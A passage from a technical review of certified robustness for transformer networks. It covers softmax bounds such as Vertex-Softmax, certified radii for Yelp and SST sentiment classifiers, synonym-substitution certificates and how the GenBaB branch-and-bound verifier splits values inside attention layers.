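| Medium | 5/256 | 30.0 | 62.4 | 69.2 | 71.6 |
| Medium | 6/256 | 11.0 | 34.2 | 39.4 | 46.0 |
| Big | 4/256 | 42.0 | 65.0 | 68.6 | 70.8 |
| Big | 5/256 | 13.0 | 29.4 | 29.6 | 41.2 |
| Big | 6/256 | 1.6 | 6.2 | 3.6 | 11.6 |

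LSE* certifies the most images in every row, and the average over the nine rows rises from 40 per cent with the step-by-step bounds to 63 per cent. LSE still certified nine instances that LSE* could not, so running several sets of bounds and keeping any proof would help a little. (The text of the paper puts the total for LSE* at 2,572 of 4,500 instances, but the percentages in its table add up to 2,837.)

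The gains were much smaller on SST-2, the two-class version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. Up to a radius of 0.04 in the embedding, all four sets of bounds certified the same share of sentences. At 0.10, the share rose from 45.0 per cent with the step-by-step bounds to 47.2 per cent with LSE, and at 0.16 it rose from 26.4 to 28.2 per cent. LSE was slightly better than LSE* here.

The softmaxes in these networks have only two or four inputs, compared with 16 for a 16-token sentence. Each MNIST network passes the whole image through a fully connected layer, then splits the result into two vectors (small) or four (medium and big), which serve as the tokens. The sentiment model reads up to 50 words but also compresses them into two vectors before its single attention layer. The random-score tests suggest that the step-by-step upper bound gets worse as the number of inputs grows, so the benefit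 might be larger for longer inputs, but the experiments do not test this.

### Solving for the whole weighted sum

All the bounds so far enclose each weight without considering how the network uses it. A verifier ultimately needs the minimum of a weighted sum, c₁a₁ + … + cₙaₙ, where the coefficients c summarize the token values and the rest of the network. For fixed coefficients and independent score ranges, the sorting method used in Ataei's analysis of attention computes this minimum exactly. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) builds a verifier around this method.

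The minimum always occurs at a vertex of the box of possible scores, where every score is at one end of its range. To see why, vary one score and hold the others fixed. With y = exp(sᵢ), the weighted sum is

(cᵢy + A) / (y + D)

where A and D collect the contributions of the other tokens. Its derivative is (cᵢD − A)/(y + D)², whose sign does not depend on y. Raising the score pulls the average towards cᵢ all the way, so moving the score to one of its ends never makes the sum larger. Repeating this for each score in turn leads from any minimum to a vertex that is at least as low.

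A box for n scores has 2ⁿ vertices, but a verifier needs to check only n + 1 of them to find the minimum weighted average, ρ. Every token with a coefficient below ρ lowers the average and should have the highest possible score, while every token with a coefficient above ρ should have the lowest. If the tokens are sorted by increasing coefficient, the minimum therefore occurs with the first m scores at their upper bounds and the rest at their lower bounds, for some m between 0 and n. The verifier can compute the weighted average for each m and take the smallest, without knowing ρ in advance.

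Suppose three tokens have coefficients −1, 0 and 2, and every score lies in [−1, 1]. Relative to a score at the bottom, a score at the top multiplies a token's exponential by e² = 7.39. The candidates are:

| Scores at the top | Weighted sum |
|---|---|
| none | 0.333 |
| first | (−7.39 + 0 + 2) / (7.39 + 1 + 1) = −0.574 |
| first and second | (−7.39 + 0 + 2) / (7.39 + 7.39 + 1) = −0.342 |
| all | 0.333 |

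The exact minimum is −0.574. Using the tightest separate range for each weight, from 0.063 to 0.787, gives a looser lower bound of −0.660, even with the constraint that the weights sum to one. This bound combines the largest possible a₁ with the smallest possible a₃, which cannot occur together because a₁ is largest when s₂ and s₃ are both low, while a₃ is smallest when s₂ is high.

Sorting takes about n log n steps, and running totals make each candidate quick to compute. For 16 tokens, there are 17 candidates instead of 65,536 vertices. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi found that the two calculations agreed to within 5 × 10⁻⁷, and the sorted version took 0.4 milliseconds instead of 114.

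They also prove that no sound method can compute a tighter lower bound from the same inputs. A method that receives only the coefficients and the score ranges must return the same bound for every network that produces them. Any point in the box could be the actual score vector of some such network, so a sound lower bound cannot exceed the weighted sum at any point in the box. It therefore cannot exceed the minimum of these sums, which Vertex-Softmax returns. A tighter bound must use information beyond the coefficients and score ranges.

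### From one row to a certified image

In a real attention layer, the coefficients also vary because the token values depend on the input. The verifier, Vertex-CROWN, replaces each coefficient with a proven lower bound, which cannot raise the sum because softmax weights are never negative. CROWN supplies the score ranges and, if there are layers after attention, a linear lower bound on the margin in terms of the attention layer's output. Vertex-CROWN then solves the minimization for every row of every head and adds the results.

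Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi first compared the exact solution with the LSE bounds of Wei and colleagues on 600 randomly generated cases for each input length. With four tokens, the exact solution certified 18.0 per cent of cases and the LSE bounds certified 12.8 per cent. With 16 tokens, the exact solution certified 0.7 per cent and the LSE bounds certified none. Neither method certified any cases with 32 or more tokens, but the exact solution gave higher lower bounds at every length, by 0.13 on average at 128 tokens.

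The largest improvements were for MNIST classifiers with one attention layer followed by a linear classifier, where the tokens are image patches. The rates are percentages of correctly classified images.

| Task | Tokens | ε | CROWN | Vertex-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 16 | 0.02 | 73.8 | 91.6 |
| 0 or 1 | 16 | 0.03 | 20.3 | 77.8 |
| 0 or 1 | 16 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 26.0 |
| 0 or 1 | 49 | 0.02 | 84.0 | 97.2 |
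| 0 or 1 | 49 | 0.03 | 46.5 | 92.5 |
| All ten digits | 16 | 0.02 | 3.3 | 12.9 |
| All ten digits | 16 | 0.03 | 0.1 | 1.2 |

Telling a 0 from a 1 is about the easiest task in image recognition, and with all ten digits the method proves few images robust. Each average also covers only two or three training runs. Resampling those runs gives a range of 39 to 67 percentage points for the second row's 57.5-point gain.

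Adding a residual connection and a two-layer network after attention makes the gains smaller. A residual connection adds the layer's input to its output. For these complete blocks, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi compute both the CROWN and the Vertex-CROWN bound for each rival class and keep the higher one, which is sound because both are valid. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothes, this hybrid raised the share of certified images from 45.6 to 48.4 per cent at ε = 0.01 and from 5.6 to 14.0 per cent at ε = 0.02. A narrower model improved from 9.6 to 25.2 per cent at ε = 0.02. On greyscale images from CIFAR-10, a dataset of photographs in ten classes, the share rose from 0.4 to 2.6 per cent at ε = 0.01. Misclassified images count as failures here, and the wider Fashion-MNIST model classifies 71 per cent of the images correctly, while the CIFAR-10 model classifies only 35 per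 cent correctly.

The hybrid is also slower, taking 1.13 seconds per image on a similar MNIST block compared with 0.11 for CROWN alone. Solving the softmax problems takes up only 0.02 per cent of this time, and nearly all the rest is spent computing the bounds that they take as input.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also compared Vertex-CROWN with α-CROWN, which tunes CROWN's slopes by gradient ascent, and with a branch-and-bound verifier with a limit of 600 seconds per instance. The next table shows the certified rates for two settings with four tokens, with the average time in brackets.

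| Method | Width 16, ε = 0.05 | Width 32, ε = 0.03 |
|---|---|---|
| CROWN | 12.5% (0.16 s) | 8.3% (0.19 s) |
| α-CROWN | 50.0% (1.5 s) | 25.0% (1.8 s) |
| Branch-and-bound | 50.0% (268 s) | 29.2% (395 s) |
| Vertex-CROWN | 62.5% (0.03 s) | 50.0% (0.04 s) |

Each setting has only 24 instances, so 62.5 per cent is 15 instances and 50 per cent is 12. In each setting, two of the branch-and-bound failures were memory or software errors. The difference in speed is much clearer than the difference in certified rates.

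All the rates come from ordinary floating-point arithmetic, without the outward rounding that a strict proof needs. Rounding errors matter most for margins close to zero. In a check of the Fashion-MNIST results at ε = 0.02, every certified margin was at least 0.0001.

### What score ranges leave out

A box of score ranges contains combinations that no input can produce, because scores in the same row share a query and often rise and fall together. For example, if a row has only two scores and they are always equal, both weights are 0.5. If each score ranges over [−1, 1], the box still allows weights from 0.12 to 0.88, and Vertex-Softmax has to include those extremes.

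The scores and the values also depend on the same input. Suppose one token's score and value both equal η, which varies between −1 and 1, and another token's are both zero. The output is η/(1 + exp(−η)), which is never below −0.27. A verifier that bounds the scores and values separately gets a lower bound of −0.73, because it combines the highest score, 1, with the lowest value, −1, which cannot occur together in the actual network.

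Adding the minima of different rows causes a similar loss, because the worst input for one row need not be the worst for another. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi estimated these losses on very small networks at ε = 0.2. With a single row of attention, their bound was 0.205 below the true minimum. Separate value ranges caused 0.157 of this gap and independent score ranges caused 0.048. Solving the softmax problem exactly instead of using the LSE bounds had already tightened the bound by another 0.048. In an example with two rows and a residual connection, independent score ranges accounted for a loss of 0.228 and minimizing each row separately for 0.151.

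Verifiers that store values as functions of shared variables can keep some of this information. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (2026) does so for polynomial zonotopes, which also allow products of noise terms. It takes exact differences of the scores and splits the log-sum-exp form into functions of one variable, each with a polynomial approximation and a proved error limit. For three scores, with d₁ and d₂ the differences between the other two scores and the score of interest, the weight is σ(−LSE), where σ is the logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) and

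LSE = d₁ + log(1 + exp(d₂ − d₁))

All the resulting weights depend on the same noise terms, so subtracting one from another preserves the dependence between them. The paper says softmax had no earlier sound treatment of this kind, but DeepT is one.

Linear bounds also keep some of the dependence on the input, while Vertex-Softmax returns a single number for each row. That number cannot cancel against other terms in the network, such as the input carried past attention by a residual connection. This probably explains why α-CROWN did better on a residual attention block at ε = 0.03, certifying 41.0 per cent of the instances compared with 33.7 per cent for Vertex-CROWN. At ε = 0.05, Vertex-CROWN did better, certifying 16.3 per cent compared with 6.7 per cent for α-CROWN. The score ranges are wider at ε = 0.05, so linear bounds on softmax lose more precision.

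## Which text encoders have been certified, and at what radii?

In most experiments on text encoders since 2020, a classifier labels a review as positive or negative, and a verifier searches for the largest change to one word's embedding that provably leaves the label the same. The reviews come from Yelp or from SST, a dataset of sentences about films. The classifiers are typically right on about 91 per cent of Yelp reviews and 83 per cent of SST sentences.

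### The first certificates

To test their 2020 verifier, Shi and colleagues trained classifiers from scratch with one to three layers, four attention heads and an embedding width of 256. They removed the division by the standard deviation from layer normalization to tighten the bounds. For each network, they took ten correctly classified sentences of up to 32 words, perturbed each word in turn and averaged the certified radii.

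The one-layer Yelp network has an average certified radius of 1.809 in the ℓ₁ norm, 0.483 in ℓ₂ and 0.043 in ℓ∞. The radii differ so much because ℓ₁ limits the sum of the changes to all 256 coordinates, while ℓ∞ limits only the largest change. Radii in different norms therefore cannot be compared.

The certified radius falls quickly with depth. On Yelp, the ℓ₂ radius drops from 0.483 with one layer to 0.149 with two and 0.072 with three. On SST, it drops from 0.454 to 0.315 and 0.173. Plain interval arithmetic certifies far smaller radii, averaging 0.0003 on Yelp with one layer and less than a billionth with three.

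Shi and colleagues also perturbed two words at once in sentences of up to 16 words. For models with one, two and three layers, the certified ℓ₂ radii were 0.290, 0.078 and 0.035 on Yelp, and 0.229, 0.149 and 0.083 on SST.

### What a distance between embeddings means

For comparison, Shi and colleagues replaced each word with every other word in the vocabulary and recorded the closest replacement that changed the answer. The average ℓ₂ distance to that replacement was between 1.0 and 1.1 on Yelp and about 0.6 on SST. On Yelp, the certified radius is 48 per cent of this distance for the one-layer network and 7 per cent for the three-layer one. On SST, it falls from 69 to 29 per cent.

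The distance to the nearest word that changes the label hardly depends on depth, so most of the fall in the certified radius probably comes from looser bounds rather than more fragile networks. The comparison is not exact, because a point in the embedding space that is not a word could change the label at a shorter distance.

The search also shows that a certificate adds little when only one word can change, because running the network on every possible replacement settles the question for all real words. The proof additionally covers only the points between words, which don't correspond to any text. Proofs become useful for text once several words can change together, because the number of combinations grows quickly. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, changing two positions gives 100 million combinations, and changing three gives a trillion.

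The typical distance between synonyms would be a more useful comparison, but Shi and colleagues do not report it, so it is unclear whether a ball of radius 0.072 contains any synonyms. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a ball in embedding space may contain few words of practical interest, and that their own 2026 experiments have the same weakness.

Embedding distances also have no fixed unit. If one multiplied all word and position embeddings in the 2020 networks by ten and divided the gain of the first normalization layer by ten, every output would stay the same, but every certified radius would be ten times larger. Scales do differ in practice. The closest label-changing word is 1.0 away in the one-layer Yelp network, but 15.4 away in a version with ordinary layer normalization.

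Within a single network, comparing certified radii can help identify which words carry the most sentiment. SST rates individual words from very negative (0) to very positive (4), so a rating's distance from 2 measures the strength of the word's sentiment. In 100 SST sentences, Shi and colleagues divided each word's certified radius by the length of its embedding, then picked out the words with the smallest and largest results. Average sentiment strength was 0.57 for the words with the smallest radii and 0.01 for those with the largest. Ranking words by gradient size separated them much less well, with averages of 0.47 and 0.40.

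### Deeper networks

The zonotope verifier DeepT followed in 2021. Zhang, Shen and colleagues ran DeepT again in *GaLileo* (2024), on Yelp classifiers with three, six and twelve layers, four heads and a width of 128. They also applied the combined forward and backward method of 2020 to three- and six-layer Yelp classifiers of the same width.

With three layers, DeepT's radii are about 1.4 times as large as those of the combined method. With six layers, they are 11 times as large in ℓ₁, 16 times in ℓ₂ and 19 times in ℓ∞. Going from three to six layers reduces the ℓ₂ radius from 0.137 to 0.0056 with the combined method, but only from 0.194 to 0.088 with DeepT. This is probably because DeepT's shared noise terms preserve cancellations that the combined method loses inside attention layers. DeepT's advantage grows fast enough with depth that the 28-fold gain Bonaert and colleagues report is plausible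 for a deep network.

The two sets of results may come from different sentences, but this cannot explain the difference at six layers. In a separate test on three groups of sentences of different lengths, the combined method's ℓ₂ radius was between 0.0047 and 0.010, far below 0.088.

The deepest of these networks has twelve layers. DeepT certifies an ℓ₂ radius of 0.025 for it and takes 112 seconds per word to find that radius, compared with 24 seconds for three layers. Certifying every word of a 20-word review separately would take about 37 minutes on the twelve-layer network.

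### GaLileo's one-step softmax bounds

Earlier verifiers built linear bounds on a softmax weight from separate bounds on exponentials, a reciprocal and products. GaLileo bounds the weight directly as a function of all n scores. The weight is smallest when the token's own score is as low as possible and all the others are as high as possible, and largest when its own score is as high as possible and the others are as low as possible.

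GaLileo's lower plane equals the weight at the lowest corner. To find the plane's slope for each score, the verifier moves only that score away from the corner and takes the smaller of the tangent's slope at the corner and the chord's slope along the edge. It builds the upper plane from the highest corner by the same rule. Since the verifier treats each score separately, it considers 2n cases instead of the 3ⁿ that Zhang and colleagues count for a direct extension of older methods.

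For two scores between −1 and 1, the smallest weight is 0.119 and the tangent slope there is 0.105. The resulting bounds are

0.329 + 0.105(s₁ − s₂) ≤ a₁ ≤ 0.671 + 0.105(s₁ − s₂)

When the scores are equal, these bounds are 0.329 and 0.671, almost the same as the 0.324 and 0.665 of the log-sum-exp bounds.

However, the formulas as printed are not sound for every range of scores. Let s₁ lie between 0 and 2 and s₂ between −2 and 0. The weight is smallest, 0.5, when both scores are 0. Raising s₁ to 2 increases it to 0.881, and so does lowering s₂ to −2. The chord slope is 0.190 in each direction, which is less than the tangent slope of 0.25, so the lower plane is

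0.5 + 0.190(s₁ − s₂)

At s₁ = 2 and s₂ = −2, this supposed lower bound is 1.26, but the true weight is 0.98.

The mistake is in the proof step that separates the scores. It shows that the total rise in the weight is at least as large as the rise along each edge, but then treats it as at least as large as the sum of those rises, which counts the same rise more than once. Upper bounds have the same problem. For 16 scores between −1 and 1, the printed upper bound falls to −0.38 at a corner where the weight is 0.009. Narrower ranges reduce the error but do not remove it.

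GaLileo's radii are therefore not proved unless the program uses different formulas. On SST networks of width 128, GaLileo's ℓ₂ radius exceeds the combined method's by 3 per cent with three layers, 34 per cent with six and 27 per cent with twelve. Running times are about the same. The abstract gives a gain of up to 3.24 times, but the largest ratio to the combined method in the results is 2.91.

GaLileo's radii are still well below DeepT's on deeper Yelp networks. With six layers, GaLileo's ℓ₂ radius is 0.0081 and DeepT's is 0.088. Zhang and colleagues also built their softmax bounds into a zonotope verifier. Its ℓ₂ radius was 0.078 with six layers, smaller than DeepT's, but 0.068 with twelve, where DeepT's was 0.025. These figures depend on the same approach to softmax, so they need the same caution.

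Zhang and colleagues also tested GaLileo with up to five words perturbed at once, in three-layer networks of width 128. They chose the words with the smallest individual radii, since an attacker would probably target those. The ℓ₂ radius on SST was 0.149 for two words, 0.073 for three and 0.047 for five. On Yelp, it was 0.070, 0.038 and 0.022. Each search took 5.7 to 7.5 seconds.

### Results from 2026

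Huang and colleagues reused the 2020 design, with one to three layers, four heads and a width of 256. They perturbed one word at a time in 20 sentences from each dataset, covering 60 word positions on Yelp and 50 on SST. Tuning the mixture of the two McCormick planes raised the average certified radius by 0.3 to 10 per cent over the fixed planes. The smallest gains were on the one-layer SST network and the largest on Yelp. Their alternative, based on tangents to quadratic surfaces, gave a smaller ℓ₂ radius than the fixed planes on the one-layer SST network (0.431 compared with 0.466).

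The paper's introduction makes a claim about 85 per cent of previously unverifiable instances. In the experiments, this figure is the share of cases in which the new methods found a larger radius than the fixed planes did, and many of those increases are small.

A single check on a three-layer network took up to 100 seconds with tuned planes and up to 21 seconds with fixed ones. Finding the radius for one word took about 15 checks, or up to 25 minutes with tuned planes.

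The choice of networks and sentences can affect the radius more than the tuning does. With fixed planes, Huang and colleagues obtained average ℓ₂ radii on Yelp of 0.307 for one layer and 0.130 for three. Shi and colleagues had obtained 0.483 and 0.072 for networks of the same size. Huang and colleagues used newly trained networks, different sentences and a different way of propagating bounds, and their averages were a third lower for one layer and 80 per cent higher for three.

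Liu and colleagues tested wider networks, with eight heads, a width of 512 and up to six layers. They also included TinyBERT, a compact version of the pretrained language model BERT, with four layers, 12 heads and a width of 312. They perturbed one word in the ℓ₁ norm and ran 140 tasks for each of ten models. They plotted the results as rescaled radii, which show relative gains but not average radii comparable with the others.

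On TinyBERT, the optimizing method o-BuFFeT certified radii up to about 2.7 times as large as those certified with fixed planes. The average time per task rose from 4 seconds to 281 on SST and from 2 to 175 on Yelp. In 2020, Shi and colleagues had left out pretrained models such as BERT because they considered them too hard to verify tightly. Certifying TinyBERT is a step toward verifying such models, although it is much smaller than BERT.

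Liu and colleagues also combined their method, o-BuFFeT, with the log-sum-exp softmax bounds, which had raised the certified share by only about two percentage points in Wei and colleagues' SST-2 tests. On a three-layer SST network at a fixed radius, the softmax bounds alone improved the proved margin by an average of 1.2 per cent, o-BuFFeT alone by 0.5 per cent, and the two together by 1.6 per cent. The combined gain is nearly the sum of the separate gains, as one would expect if the methods remove different errors.

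### The radii side by side

The table lists average certified radii for perturbing one word. All the networks have four attention heads. Radii are comparable only within one norm and between rows with the same networks, dataset and number of layers. The times, where reported, are for finding one ℓ₂ radius for one word. "Combined" is the 2020 method and "tuned planes" is the mixture of McCormick planes from 2026.

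| Networks | Dataset | Layers | Verifier | ℓ₁ | ℓ₂ | ℓ∞ | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, width 256 | Yelp | 1 | Combined | 1.809 | 0.483 | 0.043 | – |
| 2020, width 256 | Yelp | 2 | Combined | 0.512 | 0.149 | 0.013 | – |
| 2020, width 256 | Yelp | 3 | Combined | 0.284 | 0.072 | 0.006 | – |
| 2020, width 256 | SST | 1 | Combined | 2.689 | 0.454 | 0.036 | – |
| 2020, width 256 | SST | 2 | Combined | 1.969 | 0.315 | 0.024 | – |
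| 2020, width 256 | SST | 3 | Combined | 1.031 | 0.173 | 0.014 | – |
| 2024, width 128 | Yelp | 3 | Combined | 0.573 | 0.137 | 0.015 | 5.6 |
| 2024, width 128 | Yelp | 3 | DeepT | 0.795 | 0.194 | 0.021 | 24.1 |
| 2024, width 128 | Yelp | 3 | GaLileo (unsound as printed) | 0.755 | 0.181 | 0.020 | 5.5 |
| 2024, width 128 | Yelp | 6 | Combined | 0.022 | 0.0056 | 0.00058 | 26.8 |
| 2024, width 128 | Yelp | 6 | DeepT | 0.243 | 0.088 | 0.011 | 48.4 |
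| 2024, width 128 | Yelp | 6 | GaLileo (unsound as printed) | 0.034 | 0.0081 | 0.00085 | 22.2 |
| 2024, width 128 | Yelp | 12 | DeepT | 0.088 | 0.025 | 0.0028 | 112.4 |
| 2024, width 128 | SST | 3 | Combined | 1.686 | 0.328 | 0.033 | 5.9 |
| 2024, width 128 | SST | 3 | GaLileo (unsound as printed) | 1.749 | 0.337 | 0.034 | 5.8 |
| 2024, width 128 | SST | 6 | Combined | 0.470 | 0.083 | 0.0080 | 15.9 |
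| 2024, width 128 | SST | 6 | GaLileo (unsound as printed) | 0.620 | 0.111 | 0.011 | 16.0 |
| 2024, width 128 | SST | 12 | Combined | 0.018 | 0.0037 | 0.00035 | 53.8 |
| 2024, width 128 | SST | 12 | GaLileo (unsound as printed) | 0.023 | 0.0047 | 0.00046 | 52.5 |
| 2026, width 256 | Yelp | 1 | Tuned planes | 1.275 | 0.323 | 0.0275 | – |
| 2026, width 256 | Yelp | 2 | Tuned planes | 1.141 | 0.221 | 0.0173 | – |
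| 2026, width 256 | Yelp | 3 | Tuned planes | 0.715 | 0.142 | 0.0112 | – |
| 2026, width 256 | SST | 1 | Tuned planes | 2.868 | 0.468 | 0.0348 | – |
| 2026, width 256 | SST | 2 | Tuned planes | 2.124 | 0.336 | 0.0249 | – |
| 2026, width 256 | SST | 3 | Tuned planes | 1.554 | 0.279 | 0.0210 | – |

### Certifying synonym substitutions

A certificate for synonyms starts from a list of allowed replacements instead of a radius. If each word of a 20-word sentence can stay or change to one of four synonyms, there are 5²⁰ possible sentences, or about 95 trillion. A verifier can cover them all at once by defining a region that contains the allowed embeddings at each position and letting all positions vary together.

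One simple region is the smallest box that contains the embeddings of the word and its synonyms. Its limits in each coordinate are the lowest and highest values among those embeddings. Suppose embeddings had only two coordinates, with the original word at (0, 0) and two synonyms at (0.3, 0) and (0.2, 0.1). The box would be 0.3 wide and 0.1 high, with an area of 0.03. A ball centred on the original word would need a radius of 0.3 to reach both synonyms, and its area would be 0.28. Liu and colleagues point to such boxes as a remedy for balls that contain few meaningful words.

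A box still contains much more than the listed words. If a word and its only synonym differ in all 256 coordinates, the box between them has 2²⁵⁶ corners, and only two of these are words. A zonotope could instead represent the straight line between the two embeddings with a single noise term, but with more synonyms it also has to include points that are not words. The proof may fail because of one of these points even if every listed substitution is harmless.

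Bonaert and colleagues were the first to certify transformers against attacks that can replace every word of a long sequence with any of its synonyms. They report a high success rate on sequences for which checking every combination would take 100 to 1,000 times as long as certification. That factor is small compared with 95 trillion combinations, so their sentences probably had far fewer combinations.

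Balls and boxes around the original embeddings are unsuited to edits that change the length of a sentence. Deleting the third word moves every later word forward one place, so from the third position on, each ball would have to reach the embedding of the next word, which usually has an unrelated meaning. *A One-Layer Decoder-Only Transformer is a Two-Layer RNN* (2024) makes the same criticism of the 2020 and 2021 certificates, which cover only substitutions. It extends certification to insertions, deletions and swaps for decoder-only transformers, in which each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. An older tool, ARC, could already handle such edits, but only for recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time.

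## How does branch-and-bound work inside an attention layer?

The verifiers that produced the text-encoder certificates bound the margin over the whole region at once. When that bound is not positive, they can only try a smaller radius. Branch-and-bound instead splits the problem into pieces with narrower ranges. A ReLU has an obvious split point at zero, but the curved functions in an attention layer do not, so a verifier has to choose both which value to split and where to split it.

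Shi and colleagues designed GenBaB to make both choices for general nonlinear steps, including exponentials, products and divisions. It is part of α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) in 2023 and 2024.

### The loop

GenBaB keeps a pool of subproblems. Each subproblem is a list of ranges, one for every value inside the network that the verifier might split.

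1. The verifier bounds the margin over the full region with linear bound propagation. If the bound is positive, the property holds and the search ends.
2. Otherwise, it puts the intermediate bounds from this first attempt into the pool as the only subproblem.
3. It takes a subproblem from the pool and chooses a value v with range [l, u] and a split point p between l and u. This gives two new subproblems, one with v in [l, p] and one with v in [p, u].
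4. It computes new planes for the steps that use v, and a new bound on the margin for each half.
5. It discards every half with a positive bound, returns the others to the pool and goes back to step 3.

An empty pool means the property holds everywhere. If time runs out first (Shi and colleagues allowed 300 seconds per instance), the result is inconclusive. The program keeps the pool in ordinary memory and sends subproblems to the graphics processor in batches.

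A narrower range for v gives tighter planes, but linear bound propagation still minimizes over the original input region, which includes inputs that put v outside its new range. To exclude them, the verifier adds a penalty term. On the half with v ≥ p, this term is β(p − v) with β ≥ 0. It is never positive there, so adding it to a lower bound keeps the bound valid.

Suppose the lower bound is v, with v in [−1, 1] and p = 0. Minimizing v over the whole region gives −1. With β = 1, the bound becomes v + (0 − v) = 0, which is the true minimum on the half where v ≥ 0. This technique, β-CROWN, was originally used for ReLU splits. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes the same multipliers as a change to the backward pass at the split neuron. The documentation for auto_LiRPA, the library underlying α,β-CROWN, lists β-CROWN for ReLU splits and GenBaB for other nonlinear functions.

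### One split, worked through

In the earlier example of the product xy, x lies in [−1, 1] and y lies in [0, 2]. Cutting x at 0 splits this square into two rectangles of half the width, each with its own McCormick planes.

| Range of x | Lower planes for xy | Largest error | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1] | −y and 2x + y − 2 | 1 | (0, 1) |
| [−1, 0] | −y and 2x | 0.5 | (−0.5, 1) |
| [0, 1] | 0 and 2x + y − 2 | 0.5 | (0.5, 1) |

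The largest error falls from 1 to 0.5. The error is zero along the cut, because x is at an endpoint of its range in both halves.

A product xy on its own over a rectangle never needs a split, because the best mixture of the two planes gives the exact minimum of xy plus any linear function. Splitting helps when the rectangle contains combinations of x and y that cannot occur. This is common in attention because a token's query and key both depend on the same vector. Suppose x is a query entry, y = 1 + x is a key entry, and the margin is 0.6 + xy. The true minimum of the margin is 0.35, at x = −0.5.

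The table shows the loop running on this problem. Each piece uses its best mixture of planes, and the range of y stays at [0, 2].

| Piece | Lower bound on the margin | Action |
|---|---|---|
| x in [−1, 1] | −0.40 | split at 0 |
| x in [0, 1] | 0.60 | discard |
| x in [−1, 0] | −0.07 | split at −0.5 |
| x in [−1, −0.5] | 0.20 | discard |
| x in [−0.5, 0] | 0.20 | discard |

Two splits empty the pool and prove the property.

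### Splitting what goes into a step

GenBaB splits the inputs to a nonlinear step because their ranges determine the planes. Splitting the step's output can leave those ranges unchanged. In the example rectangle, suppose a verifier split the range of the product xy at 1. On the half with xy ≤ 1, x could still take every value in [−1, 1] and y every value in [0, 2], so the planes for the product would be no tighter. GenBaB can still split a step's output if that output feeds another nonlinear step. For instance, an attention score is a sum of products, and splitting it tightens the bounds on the exponential that follows.

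Shi and colleagues give another reason for organizing the search around inputs, which is that several steps can share one. Splitting a shared input narrows the range for all of them, and a method that treated each step separately would miss this. Sharing is extensive in attention. In one layer of the 16-token sentiment classifier described earlier, the 131,072 products have only 13,312 distinct inputs:

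| Value | Number per layer | Products that each one feeds |
|---|---|---|
| Query entry | 4,096 | 16 |
| Key entry | 4,096 | 16 |
| Softmax weight | 1,024 | 64 |
| Entry of a value vector | 4,096 | 16 |

Splitting one query entry tightens 16 products, one in the score for each of the 16 keys. Splitting one softmax weight tightens 64 products, one for each coordinate of the head's output.

The verifier can split the range of either factor in a product. If the ranges have widths h and k, the largest error in bounding the product is hk/4, so halving either range halves this error. The choice between them depends on which other steps use each factor and how each split affects the final bound.

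### Choosing the split point in advance

The midpoint of a range is an obvious place to split, but it can be a poor one for a function that curves more on one side. GenBaB instead looks for the point that leaves the least space between the upper and lower lines. For a step with one input, let L₁ and U₁ be the lower and upper lines on [l, p], and L₂ and U₂ the lines on [p, u]. The best p minimizes

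P(p) = ∫ from l to p of [U₁(v) − L₁(v)] dv + ∫ from p to u of [U₂(v) − L₂(v)] dv

The lines depend on p as well, since each half gets its own.

On [−2, 2], the exponential can be bounded above by its chord and below by its tangent at the midpoint. The area between these lines is 11.0 before splitting. Splitting the interval at 0 reduces the total area to 3.4, and splitting at 0.6 reduces it to 2.6, which is close to the smallest area possible with one split. The better point lies to the right of 0 because the exponential curves more there.

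For a step with two inputs, a double integral over the rectangle takes the place of the single one. For a product, each plane has an average gap of hk/4, so the volume between the upper and lower planes is h²k²/2. Splitting x at p changes this to

P(p) = (k²/2) · [(p − l)² + (u − p)²]

which is smallest at the midpoint. In the example, P(p) = 4 + 4p², compared with a volume of 8 before the split. The optimization therefore gains nothing over the midpoint for values that feed only products, such as queries and keys. It can help with exponentials and divisions.

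If a value feeds several steps, GenBaB adds up their integrals and minimizes the sum. This happens in layer normalization, where the difference between an entry and the mean goes into both a square and a division. The sum is only a rough guide, because it adds areas to volumes and doesn't account for how much each step affects the margin.

Solving this minimization at every split would take too long, so GenBaB solves it beforehand for a grid of possible ranges and stores the results in a lookup table. The ranges lie between −5 and 5, with a grid spacing of 0.01 for steps with one input and 0.1 for steps with two. During verification, the program uses the entry whose range is closest to the actual one, or splits at the midpoint if that entry gives no valid split point.

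Building the table took 746 seconds for a vision transformer, compared with 49 seconds for a network with sigmoid activations. Most of the difference probably comes from products and divisions, whose entries depend on four endpoints instead of two. The extra endpoints also increase memory use, from 4 megabytes for tables covering steps with one input to 800 megabytes for those covering steps with two. The verifier needs to build the table only once per model and can reuse it for any number of images.

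The coarse grid cannot make a proof wrong, because any point between l and u splits the range into two parts that together cover it. A badly chosen point only makes verification slower.

### Choosing the value to split

GenBaB chooses a value by estimating the bounds that each candidate would produce, using a method that Shi and colleagues call bound propagation with shortcuts. Computing the bounds for every candidate would be the most reliable way to choose, but it is far too slow because each layer has thousands of candidates and each candidate needs two bounds.

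Suppose the verifier is considering a split of v. For each half, it starts from the steps that use v, inserts their new planes and obtains a lower bound on the margin of the form

m ≥ A·v + c

Here A is the coefficient of v, and c collects the constant terms. The verifier has stored the coefficients from earlier, so it does not have to repeat the backward pass from the output to these steps.

To turn this expression into a number, it has to relate v to the network's input, which is written ξ here to avoid confusion with the factor x. An ordinary backward pass would continue through all the earlier layers. The shortcut is to reuse two linear functions that the verifier already computed when it first found the range of v:

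a_L·ξ + b_L ≤ v ≤ a_U·ξ + b_U

As in CROWN, the sign of A decides which function to use. With A⁺ = max(A, 0) and A⁻ = min(A, 0), the estimate for that half is

minimum over ξ of [ A⁺(a_L·ξ + b_L) + A⁻(a_U·ξ + b_U) + c ]

The expression is linear in ξ, so its minimum over an ℓ∞ region takes one short calculation. The verifier uses these estimates only to rank candidates. After choosing one, it computes proper bounds for both halves.

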